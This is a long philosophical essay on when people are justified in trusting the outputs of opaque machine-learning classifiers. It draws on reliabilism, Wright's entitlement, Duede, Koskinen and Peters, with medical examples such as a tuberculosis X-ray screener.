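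Appearances can also conflict, as when the software makes a patient seem healthy and a colleague's reading of the image makes her seem ill. *The problem of mutual defeat in strong phenomenal conservatism* (2026) concludes that the only way to keep conflicting appearances from defeating each other's justification is to rely on justified beliefs that do not ultimately rest on appearances. The strong version of Huemer's view does not allow such beliefs, so the paper recommends a weaker one. A clinic would normally settle the conflict with a laboratory test or the track records of the software and the colleague, and neither the software's display nor the colleague's impression can supply that evidence.

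### Assumptions that no inquiry can avoid

Crispin Wright begins with the fact that nobody can check everything in advance. A woman counting the chairs in a room assumes that her eyes are working. She could test them with an eye chart, but reading the chart would also depend on her eyes. Wright calls something a presupposition of an inquiry if anyone who doubted it beforehand would also have to doubt that the inquiry was worth anything. An inquirer is entitled to take a presupposition for granted if she has no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure.

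Unlike Burge's entitlement, which comes from a competence that is in fact reliable, Wright's comes from the structure of inquiry and gives no evidence that the presupposition is true. He therefore describes the attitude it supports as trust, not belief. He also discusses a worry he calls leaching. If the woman has no evidence that her eyes work, the risk that they don't seems to make her conclusion about the chairs risky too.

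A nurse who uses the classifier to check a patient for tuberculosis presupposes that it is working on this image. If she doubted that, she would have no reason to trust the score. But she can justify the presupposition with a sputum test or a set of images with known answers, neither of which depends on the software. Both are more secure than the untested assumption that the software works, so Wright's second condition fails.

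A clinic doesn't meet Wright's condition just because it has no laboratory at hand. The condition is that a justification would have to rest on something equally insecure, and the lack of a laboratory doesn't show that it would. Checks do have to stop somewhere. Even a laboratory technician trusts her reagents and her microscope, and medicine may have to presuppose that its instruments are not all misleading at once. But this doesn't imply that any particular instrument may go unchecked.

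Learned models would be more like eyesight in this respect if they processed every X-ray, laboratory result and patient record, because nobody could then test one model without relying on others. Even then, a hospital could keep some older methods for comparison. It would be strange if the hospital became entitled to trust its software by discarding the means of checking it.

Wright describes another entitlement that works like a bet. A castaway with nothing to eat but unfamiliar fruit should eat it, because she will starve if she doesn't. Similarly, a person has good reason to trust a source if doing so is her only hope of finding something out and trusting it wrongly would leave her no worse off. A nurse is seldom in that position, because a false report of "no tuberculosis" can lead her to send home a patient whose cough and fever would otherwise have prompted a sputum test.

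### Reliable processes

Under Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, quote Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine tastes no better than a good cup from an unreliable one, but the owner of the reliable machine can expect another good cup tomorrow.

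The believer does not need to know that the process is reliable. If the software is reliable, the nurse who has never heard of its evaluation has a justified belief, and so does her well-informed colleague, although only the colleague can explain why. The theory suits learned sensors well because it bases justification on reliability, which engineers already measure. Vandenburgh (2023) points out in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that the chance that a belief based on a model is true equals the model's accuracy over the relevant set of situations.

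Keith Lehrer devised Mr Truetemp, the man with the secret implant, as a counterexample to reliabilism. Truetemp never wonders where his thoughts about the temperature come from or checks them against a thermometer. He accepts, correctly, that it is 104 degrees. His process is reliable, so reliabilism seems to imply that he is justified and perhaps that he knows. Lehrer thinks Truetemp doesn't know, because he has no idea that these thoughts are reliable.

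Reliabilists have several replies. Goldman's early theory already required that the believer have no other reliable process available that would have led her to drop the belief. Truetemp presumably knows that people can't normally tell the temperature to the degree, so a moment's reflection should make him hesitate. This reply works for an adult, but not for a child who has never learned what people can and can't sense. Other reliabilists accept the verdict. Ernest Sosa distinguishes animal knowledge, which needs only a reliable ability, from reflective knowledge, which also needs some view of where the belief comes from. On this view, Truetemp could have animal knowledge without reflective knowledge.

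A hospital could put a nurse in Truetemp's position by adding the line "tuberculosis likely" to patients' notes without telling her that software had written it. She might believe these lines and nearly always be right, but she would not know that the software was meant for patients aged 15 and over, so she would also believe the line in a nine-year-old's notes. Even if reliability is enough to justify her belief, she needs to know something about the source to recognise a defeater.

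### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations. In their view, a researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation. They look for justification outside the program because nobody can follow all the steps of a large simulation. If justification required inspecting those steps, scientists would hardly ever be justified in believing the results.

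Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek require that the methods people use to establish a simulation's reliability must themselves be shown to be reliable. For instance, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start from a random arrangement of households. If the random-number generator is faulty, researchers can't trust the result, however well the rest of the program works. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of justification ends.

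They identify four sources of reliability:

- Verification shows that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis compares different models to see whether they agree.
- A history of successes and failures shows which techniques have worked.
- Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether the results are plausible. Durán and Formanek call this a rather weak source when it stands alone.

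Verification can establish less about a learned classifier that detects fluid around a lung, because there are no equations for the fluid that the program was meant to solve. Robustness analysis also needs care, because models can agree when they share an error. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy that agreed closely on when it would peak, though one had 5–10% more of the population affected. Researchers had given both the same starting conditions, so an error there could have made both wrong. Similarly, two classifiers that learned from the same radiologists' reports may agree because both reproduce the radiologists' mistakes.

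Juan Durán has since extended the theory to machine learning, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies it to medicine. In *Beyond Transparency* (2026), Durán holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. Such a system gives true outputs most of the time, and its makers must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained it in line with what he calls reliability indicators. A preprint of the chapter (Durán, 2025) has "algorithm" where the final version has "algorithmic system", a change that brings in the people and practices around the program. Durán also says that reliability is a propensity to get things right over an appropriate range of cases, so a good record is only evidence of reliability.

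He compares the indicators with the things that make people trust a microscope, such as the laws of optics behind its design, the observer's skill and a scientific community able to judge her reports. He sorts the indicators into three types.

**Technical performance** covers how developers collect their data, choose an architecture, test the program and handle errors. For the X-ray classifier, it would include the comparison with laboratory evidence of the bacteria. Durán's example of failure is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested its software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and its operators had too little training to interpret them.

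**Computer-based scientific practice** concerns whether the system makes use of established concepts and knowledge. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they assigned the labels at random and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that this gave them no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal, because nothing in the system drew on what is known about crime. (He reads the score as being right about 95% of the time. It is in fact the chance that the network ranks a random photograph from the criminal set above a random one from the other set.)

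Durán uses the term **social construction of reliability** for the debates, replications and criticism through which a community accepts or rejects a system. He mentions a network that predicted the risk to patients with pneumonia and rated those with asthma as low-risk. The finding was statistically accurate, but the patients in the network's data had received different care, and physicians tend to assume that such a prediction compares patients who receive the same care. A doctor who made that assumption might send home a patient with asthma, even though such patients did well only because hospitals looked after them more closely.

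Durán acknowledges that his theory gives no way to weigh the indicators or resolve conflicts between them. It is also unclear whether reliability or the indicators justify a belief. An amateur might build a classifier that gives true outputs most of the time without following any accepted practice. The classifier would be reliable but would fail the theory's requirement about how it was made. The sensible reading is that reliability justifies the belief, while the indicators help people find out which systems are reliable. On that reading, a nurse who uses a reliable system can still be in Truetemp's position, because the developers and regulators have the evidence of its reliability and the nurse does not.

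Humphreys objects that counting correct outputs leaves out how bad the wrong ones are. A face-recognition program might identify the right suspect in nearly every case but place an innocent person at a crime scene in one. That error hardly changes the program's success rate, but Humphreys thinks it can be reason enough to stop calling the program reliable.

Durán (*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, 2025) replies that people should first find out which indicator failed. If the indicator holds only in certain conditions, as when a program meant for uncovered faces is used on people in masks, they can suspend their trust until those conditions return. If a better indicator becomes available, they should switch to it. An indicator may also be missing. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse, flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her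 name. In this case, Durán relies on people to check critical outputs against the patient's history, which amounts to giving up default trust in those outputs.

Durán also allows that some serious errors are random faults. If a serious error does not recur when someone runs the program again under similar conditions, it was probably random, and the program may still be reliable. This test is of little use for a typical image classifier, which gives the same score whenever it receives the same image, so nearly all its errors would recur and count as systematic.

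### Reliable over which cases?

Reliabilism also faces the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman have pressed hardest. The process that produces a belief belongs to many classes, and these can have very different success rates. Reliabilism gives no rule for choosing the class whose success rate determines whether the belief is justified.

In a hypothetical case, two hospitals have tested a chest X-ray classifier on 2,000 images. A nurse at Hospital B now uses it on an image, taken with a portable machine, of a man who has had tuberculosis before. The invented figures below are for classes of images that include his.

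| Class of images | Images tested | Correct outputs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 2,000 | 1,800 | 90% |
| Hospital B | 1,000 | 860 | 86% |
| Portable machines | 800 | 660 | 82.5% |
| Patients with earlier tuberculosis | 180 | 120 | 67% |
| All three of these features together | 80 | 40 | 50% |

If the relevant process is "using this classifier", the nurse's belief comes from a process that is right nine times in ten. If it is "using this classifier on portable images of previously infected patients at Hospital B", the process is no more reliable than a coin toss. Every figure in the table is correct, so the table doesn't settle which process is relevant. Choosing the narrowest class doesn't help either, because that class contains only this man's image, and the success rate there is either 100% or 0%. A belief would then count as justified if and only if it was true.

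James Beebe has proposed a statistical answer. He starts with all cases that use the same procedure for the same task and divides them into narrower classes until no further factor changes the success rate. This explains why 90% is the wrong figure for the man in the example. But the classifier always gives the same score to the same image, so a detailed enough description of the image and the patient will always separate its successes from its failures, and the division will continue until each class contains a single case.

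Another answer is that the right class depends on the purpose of the question. A ministry choosing software for the whole country may reasonably look at all the images, while the nurse needs a figure for patients like hers. Computational reliabilism partly supports this answer. Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally, and cites Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer-treatment software, whose recommendations in South Korea and Denmark often differed from those of local doctors. But his phrase "an appropriate range of cases" does not specify how to choose the range, and he quotes Stefan Buijsman's demand for a method of determining it.

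It makes sense to base default trust on the narrowest classes that a user can recognise at the time and for which the evaluation has enough cases. The nurse can see that the image came from a portable machine and can read about the earlier tuberculosis in the notes. If she could know about the 50% figure, she can't excuse herself by quoting the 90% figure. Using these classes doesn't solve the philosophical problem, since unrecorded facts may also affect whether the output is right.

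### Success rates and knowledge

Suppose the hospital has settled on a class and the success rate is high. Vandenburgh accepts that a belief based on such a model can be justified, but argues that people should trust a model only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. He uses a case long discussed by legal philosophers, in which a bus causes a crash and the only evidence about who owned it is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the city's buses. The belief that a Blue Bus was responsible is probably true, but nobody could know it on this evidence, and a court should not hold the company liable. The 80% figure would be the same whichever company's bus had caused the crash.

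Some models offer little more than evidence of this kind. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that hardly ever reports it will be right about 98% of the time, even if its reports have nothing to do with who is ill. A model may also learn the wrong feature. Vandenburgh describes a Covid detector whose training images of infected and healthy patients came from different collections. The collections differed in how much space there was above the patients' shoulders, and the detector used that difference, so it could be right about a patient because of how she was standing.

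Vandenburgh explains what is missing using the safety condition, which requires that a belief could not easily have been false. The Covid detector's correct report was unsafe if it would still have reported Covid had the lungs been healthy and the space above the shoulders the same. Safety also depends on where the detector is used. A detector that mistakes SARS for Covid may give safe reports in a city without SARS, but in a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct diagnoses of Covid are unsafe because the patient could easily have had SARS instead.

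Safety does not require a model to ignore every irrelevant feature. Vandenburgh gives the example of a program that reports whether x is 0 or 1 but also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and reports 1 if z is greater than 0.5. When x and y are both 1, z is 1.3, and an explanation of the result would show that y contributed. But without y, z would still be 1, and the program would give the same report. When x is 0, z is 0 whatever y is. The program is never wrong, so a method that highlights odd features gives a reason to investigate a model but doesn't prove that its outputs are unsafe.

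A reliabilist can agree with much of this. Goldman offered reliability as an account of justification, and he also published the case of the painted barn fronts, which shows that a reliable process can produce a true belief that is not knowledge. Durán and Formanek already list robustness analysis among their sources of reliability. Some reliabilists also hold that a strange feature inside a model matters only if it leads to errors in practice. This is fair where conditions never change, but a hospital that buys a scanner from another manufacturer will want to know whether the model had learned to recognise the old scanner.

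The comparison with the Blue Bus case also has limits. The city's bus statistics are unconnected to the particular crash, whereas a classifier's score depends on an image of this patient's chest. If the model responds to signs of disease in the lungs, a healthy patient would usually have received a different score. The comparison therefore fits a model that relies on shoulder space much better than one that responds to signs of tuberculosis.

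Vandenburgh's conclusion also depends on the principle that people should neither stop inquiring nor act until they know. Applied strictly, this principle would rule out much of ordinary medicine, since laboratory tests are also sometimes wrong. A nurse who sends a flagged patient for a sputum test does not need to know that he has tuberculosis, because the flag only begins an inquiry.

A negative report usually does end the inquiry, because the patient goes home. In the screening van, where 10 people in 1,000 have tuberculosis, software with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% leaves 892 people unflagged, only one of whom is ill. Its negative reports are therefore right 99.9% of the time. This is a weaker reason to trust them than it appears, because most of that accuracy comes from the rarity of the disease. If the nurse had tossed a coin for each person, her negative reports would have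 been right 99% of the time.

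## The view that learned models need grounds of their own

The coin-tossing nurse shows that a source can have an excellent record without a good method. Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that records of success have a more general weakness. He asks what justifies a scientist in believing that a deep learning model (a many-layered neural network, the kind behind most modern image classifiers) is reliable.

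Duede argues that a model's past success is not enough to justify trusting its outputs, and neither are the grounds scientists have for trusting instruments and experts. He still thinks scientists can be justified in trusting deep learning, and cites its scientific successes as evidence. In his view, the justification is of a new kind that philosophers have yet to work out.

### Why a good record is not enough

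Nobody can calculate deep learning's overall success rate, because nobody has a record of all the failed attempts to train a model. The figure would be of little use anyway, since one team's failure is not evidence about another team's classifier.

A particular model's score on held-out images is much better evidence, but Duede gives two reasons why it is not conclusive. The first is underspecification: training can produce many networks that have equally good test scores but behave differently in use. The second is that some kinds of data contain far more extreme cases than a bell curve would suggest. Each kind of extreme case may be rare, but there are so many kinds that it is not unusual to meet one. A test set could include a hundred kinds of unusual chest and still omit one that the nurse later sees.

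Scientists could inspect a more transparent model to see whether it had picked up the right features. They can't do this with a deep network, so they don't know in which cases its past accuracy is no longer a reason to trust its output.

A process reliabilist could accept all of this and still count beliefs from a reliable classifier as justified. Duede asks what entitles people to believe that the classifier is reliable, and a hospital has to answer that question before it buys the software.

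### Geiger counters, simulations and experts

A Geiger counter contains a gas with a voltage across it. When radiation knocks an electron loose from the gas, the voltage drives that electron into other atoms, freeing more electrons, until there is enough charge to detect. If the voltage is high enough, this happens as a matter of physical law. Duede calls such devices physically mediated instruments. People are justified in trusting such an instrument if they have good reason to believe that an unbroken physical process connects its behaviour with what it measures.

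Duede denies that a deep learning model works in this way. Its output is a mathematical function of its input, so a different computer would give the same score, and in principle a person could calculate it by hand. The model needs a computer to produce an answer in a reasonable time, but the physics of the computer is not what makes the answer right.

Simulations are theoretically mediated instruments, which carry out a procedure based on known principles. For example, no exact formula gives the motion of a double pendulum, so a program approximates it by numerical methods. Nobody can check every step of a large simulation, but Duede does not think this matters, because mathematicians can explain why the methods work and when they apply. A program that guessed the pendulum's position at random might occasionally be right, but nobody would be justified in believing it.

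Engineers know that each layer of a network calculates weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, but not what principle those sums implement, so they can't say when that principle applies. Biologists can face the same problem when they use software to find out what a protein does. *Microbial diversity as a foundation for biological AI* contrasts BLAST, a standard search tool, with newer protein language models. BLAST scores a protein by aligning it with others, and a biologist can inspect the alignment, but she can't easily trace a language model's score back to any biological feature.

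In 2022, Duede saw no good reason to assume that networks contain understandable rules, though researchers might one day find some. The methods he reviews mostly estimate how a model would respond to small changes in one input. A saliency map, for instance, marks the parts of an image that most affected the output. It may show that the top of the left lung mattered for one patient, but not what the network would do with the next patient.

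The remaining case is trust in experts. A physicist who can't follow a mathematician's proof may still believe the theorem because he knows that she is well regarded and that other mathematicians have reviewed her work. Duede calls these higher-order reasons, meaning reasons to think that good reasons exist. They justify the physicist's belief only if somebody has the first-order reasons, in this case the proof. Duede quotes John Hardwig's remark that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence.

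A nurse may have higher-order reasons to trust a classifier, such as a WHO recommendation. But even if the network has reasons for its score, nobody can examine them the way a mathematician examines a proof. Duede therefore doesn't need to settle whether a network can have reasons.

### Instruments that people trusted before they understood them

Physical instruments seem to be a counterexample. Galileo improved his telescopes although the optics of his day could not explain them, and alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before anyone had the concept of pH. *Starting at Go*, an article about protein prediction, points out that X-rays transformed medicine long before quantum mechanics could explain them.

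Duede himself discusses several of these cases and replies that users did not need a theory, only good reason to believe that some reliable physical process was at work. But early users of mercury thermometers relied on an observed correlation between heat and the height of the column, which looks very much like a track record. Duede also cannot say that mercury is more consistent than a classifier, since a typical classifier always gives the same score to the same image.

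A defender of this view could argue that a few tests of a thermometer support conclusions about many untested temperatures. Someone who has checked one at 20 and 30 degrees can reasonably expect a sensible reading at 25, because the column rises smoothly. An image of 320 by 320 pixels, however, has 102,400 brightness values, and no test set covers more than a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. A small change to an image can also have a large effect on a model's output. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen 2023) describes a small, round, brightly coloured patch, designed by Brown and colleagues, that anyone could print and place in a scene. Image classifiers then reported a toaster, whatever else was in the picture.

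This reply makes the difference one of degree. Engineers could test a learned model about as thoroughly as a thermometer if it had only two or three inputs and responded smoothly to them. It would then be hard to explain why trusting it required a new kind of justification.

A second objection is that a classifier joined to a camera is a physical instrument. In X-ray imaging, for example, X-rays pass through the patient and strike a detector, which produces electrical signals that a computer turns into a score, and every step is physical. Duede accepts that many instruments combine physical and theoretical processes, but says that each process needs the appropriate type of justification. On that view, trust in the detector can be justified in much the same way as trust in a Geiger counter, but trust in the network needs a separate justification.

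This seems right, because a causal chain is not enough to justify trusting an output. An unbroken causal chain also linked each patient to the output of the Covid detector that relied on the space above patients' shoulders. Unlike the owner of a Geiger counter, a hospital often does not know which feature of the world produces its classifier's output.

A track record may also count for more than Duede allows. Philosophers of science have long argued that the predictive success of a theory would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, defend a version of this argument for systems such as AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. If such a system succeeds because it accurately represents important aspects of its target, its past successes give some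 reason to expect more. But the argument works only when other explanations of the success are unlikely. Shoulder space, for example, explained the Covid detector's success. A classifier that succeeds with images from many countries and makes of machine leaves fewer alternative explanations open.

Duede expects the new justification to come from experiments on the models, with the methods scientists already use to study nature. *Microbial diversity as a foundation for biological AI* mentions one such study, in which researchers used a trainable version of AlphaFold2 and found that it learned the components of protein structure in a hierarchical order.

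People also calibrate thermometers by experiment, so one can fairly question how new this is. Duede answers in a footnote that thermometers are physical, while networks are mathematical functions. This reply is weak because experiments can reveal how a function behaves, as those with the toaster patch did. It is harder to determine how much experimenting would justify a given degree of trust, and Duede leaves that to later work.

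### Leads and findings

Opacity matters much less when people use an output only as a lead. Duede holds that opacity is irrelevant where scientists can verify the output independently, and that it becomes a problem when they treat the output itself as a claim about the world. He draws on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they support them. For example, a chemist may get an idea from a dream, as long as a sound experiment supports it.

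Mathematicians have used a network this way to study knots. They suspected that a knot's geometry was connected to its algebraic properties, so they trained a network to predict one algebraic property, the signature, from geometric measurements. The network was about 78% accurate, which suggested that a connection existed, and three of the measurements mattered most. The mathematicians used these three to form a conjecture, corrected it when they found counterexamples, and proved the corrected version. Someone who doubts the theorem can read the proof, which does not depend on the network.

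Geophysicists took a similar approach to earthquakes. On a measure where chance scores 0.5, the best existing theory of where aftershocks occur scored 0.583, and a network scored 0.85. The researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three that explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. They could then use these quantities to improve the theory, which needed evidence of its own.

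A clinic may treat a flag from its software as a lead to check and a negative report from the same software as a finding. Duede's argument counts against only the second use. Following leads can still do harm, because a clinic with few sputum tests may use them on the wrong patients.

### When the measuring instrument learns

Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, argues that training affects both what an instrument measures and how accurately it measures it. In the classical picture, engineers specify how an instrument turns a physical signal into a value and calibrate it against known standards, and scientists then interpret the value. With a learned instrument, some of that interpretation happens during training. The choices of training data and loss function (the formula that penalises wrong answers) therefore become part of the measurement procedure.

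In the CheXpert collection, for example, many labels for consolidation are uncertain. A network trained with these labels counted as positive learns to predict something like "a radiologist would at least mention consolidation as a possibility", while one trained with them counted as negative learns something closer to "a radiologist would say that consolidation is present". Both would display a score labelled "consolidation", and a doctor comparing them might think that one was less accurate when they were predicting slightly different things.

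Žliobaitė does not think this creates a new kind of uncertainty, because scientists have always had incomplete knowledge of their instruments. Incomplete knowledge normally limits the conclusions they draw from a measurement, but with a learned instrument it also affects what counts as the measurement.

Her claim is more convincing for some outputs than for others. What counts as consolidation depends partly on what radiologists are willing to call consolidation, so the choice of labels helps define it. Tuberculosis, by contrast, is an infection with particular bacteria, whatever the training data contain. Poorly chosen data can make a network bad at detecting the disease, but a laboratory test can expose the mistake.

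Žliobaitė also explains why familiar safeguards may be less effective. Calibration may show only how the instrument performs on data like those used to calibrate it. Two hospitals trying to replicate a result may have versions of the same product with different training data or updates, so they may disagree even if neither made an error. Peer reviewers can read the reported accuracy but may have no access to the assumptions behind it. Doctors who use the product often lack that access too, because its makers usually trained and validated it elsewhere. She warns that people may then treat a confidence score as a substitute for judging whether the result deserves belief.

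### Who answers for the instrument

Most people who use instruments could never have checked them. A traveller looks at a station clock and hurries to the platform without wondering how the clock works, because she expects the railway to keep it accurate. In a 2020 paper, Goldberg explains reliance on instruments through such social practices and the expectations they support, and says that some of these practices create "epistemically engineered environments". Relying on an instrument differs from relying on a speaker, but it can also be a way of depending on others for knowledge.

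On this account, the nurse's trust might be reasonable because other people have made it unnecessary for her to check. Developers test the software, regulators review it, and the clinic's managers set a threshold. Koskinen doubts that this arrangement can work when the instrument is an opaque network.

She begins with what she calls the necessary trust view, which many philosophers of science share. On this view, scientists have to trust one another because research teams divide their work so finely that no member can check all of it. This trust goes beyond relying on a colleague to be accurate, because a colleague who invents data betrays the others, and they can hold her responsible. Peer review and the duty to document one's work keep this trust from being blind.

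An astronomer who doesn't understand a traditional detector can trust the people who built it, just as someone crossing a bridge trusts its engineers. Koskinen argues that users can't rely on developers in this way when a network is opaque, because even the developers don't understand all the steps that matter to the result. Her concern is with what Boge and Paul Grünke call fundamentally opaque processes, in which no one can know all the relevant elements. She adds that instruments can have value judgements built into them. For example, the right balance between missed cases and false alarms depends partly on which mistake is worse. If training produces such a balance without anyone understanding it, nobody can properly take responsibility for it.

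Koskinen accepts that computational reliabilism describes well how scientists use these systems, but says it explains only how scientists can rely on them. She also considers treating the scientist and the software as a single extended agent. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard require the human part of such an agent to be able to respond when something goes wrong. A scientist will probably notice if her classifier labels a seagull as a toaster, but not if it makes an equally bad but less obvious mistake. Andy Clark drops this requirement, since people don't monitor their own memories in that way either. Koskinen replies that science is stricter than everyday life, and that historians do not simply accept what people remember.

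In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) objects that Koskinen asks too much of the people responsible. Taking responsibility for a system's output could require understanding everything that leads to it, or only designing, monitoring and controlling the system so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. Peters argues that the first standard is absurd. Parents are responsible for the damage a three-year-old does, though they don't understand all the processes in the child's brain. Researchers don't fully understand their own minds either, so by this standard nobody, including the researcher, could take responsibility for a researcher's conclusions. Developers can meet the second standard, and Peters worries that Koskinen's view gives them an excuse not to try.

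He adds that scientists can often avoid the problem by choosing a transparent model, such as a short decision tree, which may perform just as well. The evidence he cites concerns data that already come in meaningful categories, such as age or blood pressure, so it applies less to the raw pixels of an X-ray.

Koskinen replied in 2024 that moral and legal responsibility differ from the kind of responsibility that science needs. Developers may be to blame for releasing a tool that they can't vouch for. The example of the parent supports her, since a parent who pays for a broken window may still not know what the child will do next. She also says that when researchers classify data, someone must be able to explain the criteria on request. The researchers' minds may be opaque, but they can give others what they need to evaluate the result.

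Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, answers with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to amyloid plaques, describes her training and mentions that her earlier diagnoses were highly accurate. Software can in principle provide similar support by highlighting the features that affected the output and reporting how the model was trained and how accurate it is. Developers can test the highlighting, for instance by masking those features and checking whether the model performs worse. Besides reliability, Peters requires, among other things, continued monitoring, cooperation with scientists and reasonably faithful explanations, and he suggests that trust should come in degrees.

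Peters is right that full transparency is too much to demand, but his two cases are not quite parallel. Another doctor can look at the spots on the scan, decide whether they are plaques and consider what medicine knows about plaques and Alzheimer's, whether or not the spots really caused the first doctor's judgement. A highlighted area shows where the network responded, but not what it responded to. If the second doctor finds plaques there, the software has given her a useful lead and she has her own reason for the diagnosis. If she sees nothing unusual, she has little more than the model's accuracy to rely on.

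### Whether dependence on AI raises anything new

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, thinks that accuracy can be enough if the right people have tested it. He offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen's argument. Scientists rely on the program although nobody fully understands it, and he argues that this is justified if researchers have convincingly established that it is reliable for the purpose at hand. The scientists still need to trust that those researchers did the tests properly, but nobody needs to understand the network.

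This also suggests a reply to Duede. Hardwig's chain of authority has to end with someone who has the evidence, and the people who compared a classifier's scores with laboratory results have evidence of how often the scores are right, though not of why the network gave them. Whether that is enough depends on the range of cases they tested, so Duede's worry about untested cases remains. Koskinen could add that testers can take responsibility for the balance of errors only if they have thought to measure it. A team that reports a single accuracy figure for all patients can't say whether the software misses more disease in women than in men.

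AlphaFold shows that scientists are willing to rely on an opaque model. According to *Scientific slop*, researchers had cited it nearly 50,000 times, and by 2025 it had become part of the infrastructure of biochemistry. But wide use does not by itself justify that reliance. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) presents three claims that cannot all be true: AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, predictions count as such knowledge only if they can be derived from established principles, and scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque. The paper keeps the first two and rejects the third, arguing that a community can have scientific knowledge that no individual has. Song (2026) also emphasises the community, arguing that the reliability of AlphaFold's predictions comes from how they fit together with other scientific products and the people who use them, and not merely from a match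 with the proteins.

*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) likewise describes AI as the newest member of an old network of people and instruments that depend on one another. It adds that some members deserve more trust than others, so a model doesn't earn the trust people place in the other members just by joining.

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) rejects the comparison between relying on AI and ordinary reliance on experts. When a physicist relies on a mathematician, somebody in the community understands the theorem, and others can question her about it. If no human understands an AI system's output, the community lacks that understanding. This is a serious loss if the aim of science is human understanding, as the paper holds. It matters less to a nurse, who can do her job well with a correct diagnosis that nobody can explain.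 But the paper also argues that people should keep checking AI systems until they can confirm the systems' reliability without relying on AI, and this practical argument does apply to her.

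## Who or what gives a learned sensor its function

A clinic can catch a classifier's errors only if somebody has settled what its outputs should indicate. Suppose every radiologist who looks at an X-ray overlooks a patch of consolidation, and the software gives the image a low score. The software is right if the score is meant to predict what radiologists would write, but wrong if it is meant to describe the patient's lungs.

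Theories that base trust on proper function usually explain the function of eyesight by the history of the species or the individual. A learned sensor's function has more possible sources: what its developers intended, the training that strengthened some of its responses and weakened others, and the purposes of its current users. Usually these agree, so it doesn't matter which one sets the function. When they conflict, the same output can be a success by one standard and a failure by another.

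In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a bank's credit-scoring program, SmartCredit. It gives a customer, Lucie, a score of 550, and she asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The engineers trained a general network on millions of old cases to reproduce human assessors' scores. With different training data, the same network could have learned to predict people's favourite films, so nothing in its original design makes 550 a number about credit.

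Cappelen and Dever say such a program's purpose might come from its designers' intentions, from whatever helps the program itself survive, or from the goals of the people and the program taken together. They don't choose between these, but they suggest preferring whichever would give the people interpreting the outputs the most knowledge. That may be a sensible way to interpret a program, but it would be a poor way to defend trusting one, because it favours interpretations that make its outputs correct.

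### Design functions and selected functions

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, try to explain how a machine can be trustworthy although it has no goodwill or character. In their view, an AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet its obligations, which come from its functions.

An artefact has a design function, which comes from its maker's intentions and doesn't require success (Simion and Kelp mention the Museum of Failed Inventions). It can also have a selected function, as a heart does. A kitchen knife has both, since its maker intended it to cut and people have kept making knives because earlier ones cut well.

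A sensor can work as designed and still do its job badly if the design is poor. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-diagnosis program whose flawed design leaves it unable to detect the simplest, most common tumours. In a worse version, the design includes a line that makes the program crash whenever it encounters one. Both programs work exactly as designed, but they are plainly less trustworthy than a competitor that finds common tumours, so design can't be the only standard for trustworthiness.

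Simion and Kelp hold that selected functions override design functions. Cancer-diagnosis programs still exist partly because programs of that type recognise tumours, so one that can't is malfunctioning even if it follows its design perfectly. They argue that, for anything with a function, doing the job reliably takes priority over following the design, and that designers tend to change their plans when they find a more reliable way to do the job.

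The verdict is right, but it may not depend on selected functions. The designer of the flawed program presumably intended it to find tumours and chose a bad plan for doing so. Plantinga's theory allows a designer to settle a thing's purpose and its plan separately, and here we can judge the plan bad by the purpose alone. The claim that designers follow success also holds only if they hear about failures. If customers never learn which tumours a company's program missed, the company has no reason to change the design.

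Relying on the history of a type also requires choosing the type. The first program to estimate blood pressure from a voice recording would have no predecessors that did so, so it would have only a design function. But if it counts as a medical sensor, it has a long history behind it. Reliabilists face the same difficulty in choosing the class of cases over which to measure success.

### Systems that succeed at something other than accuracy

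Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, accepts Simion and Kelp's account of the diagnostic program but doubts that it extends much further. He says such a program has a representational function, which is to get things right about the world. Engineers adjust it for accuracy and value it only to the extent that it is accurate. His example is software that uses the appearance of a bladder tumour to predict, more reliably than people can, whether the cancer is likely to spread.

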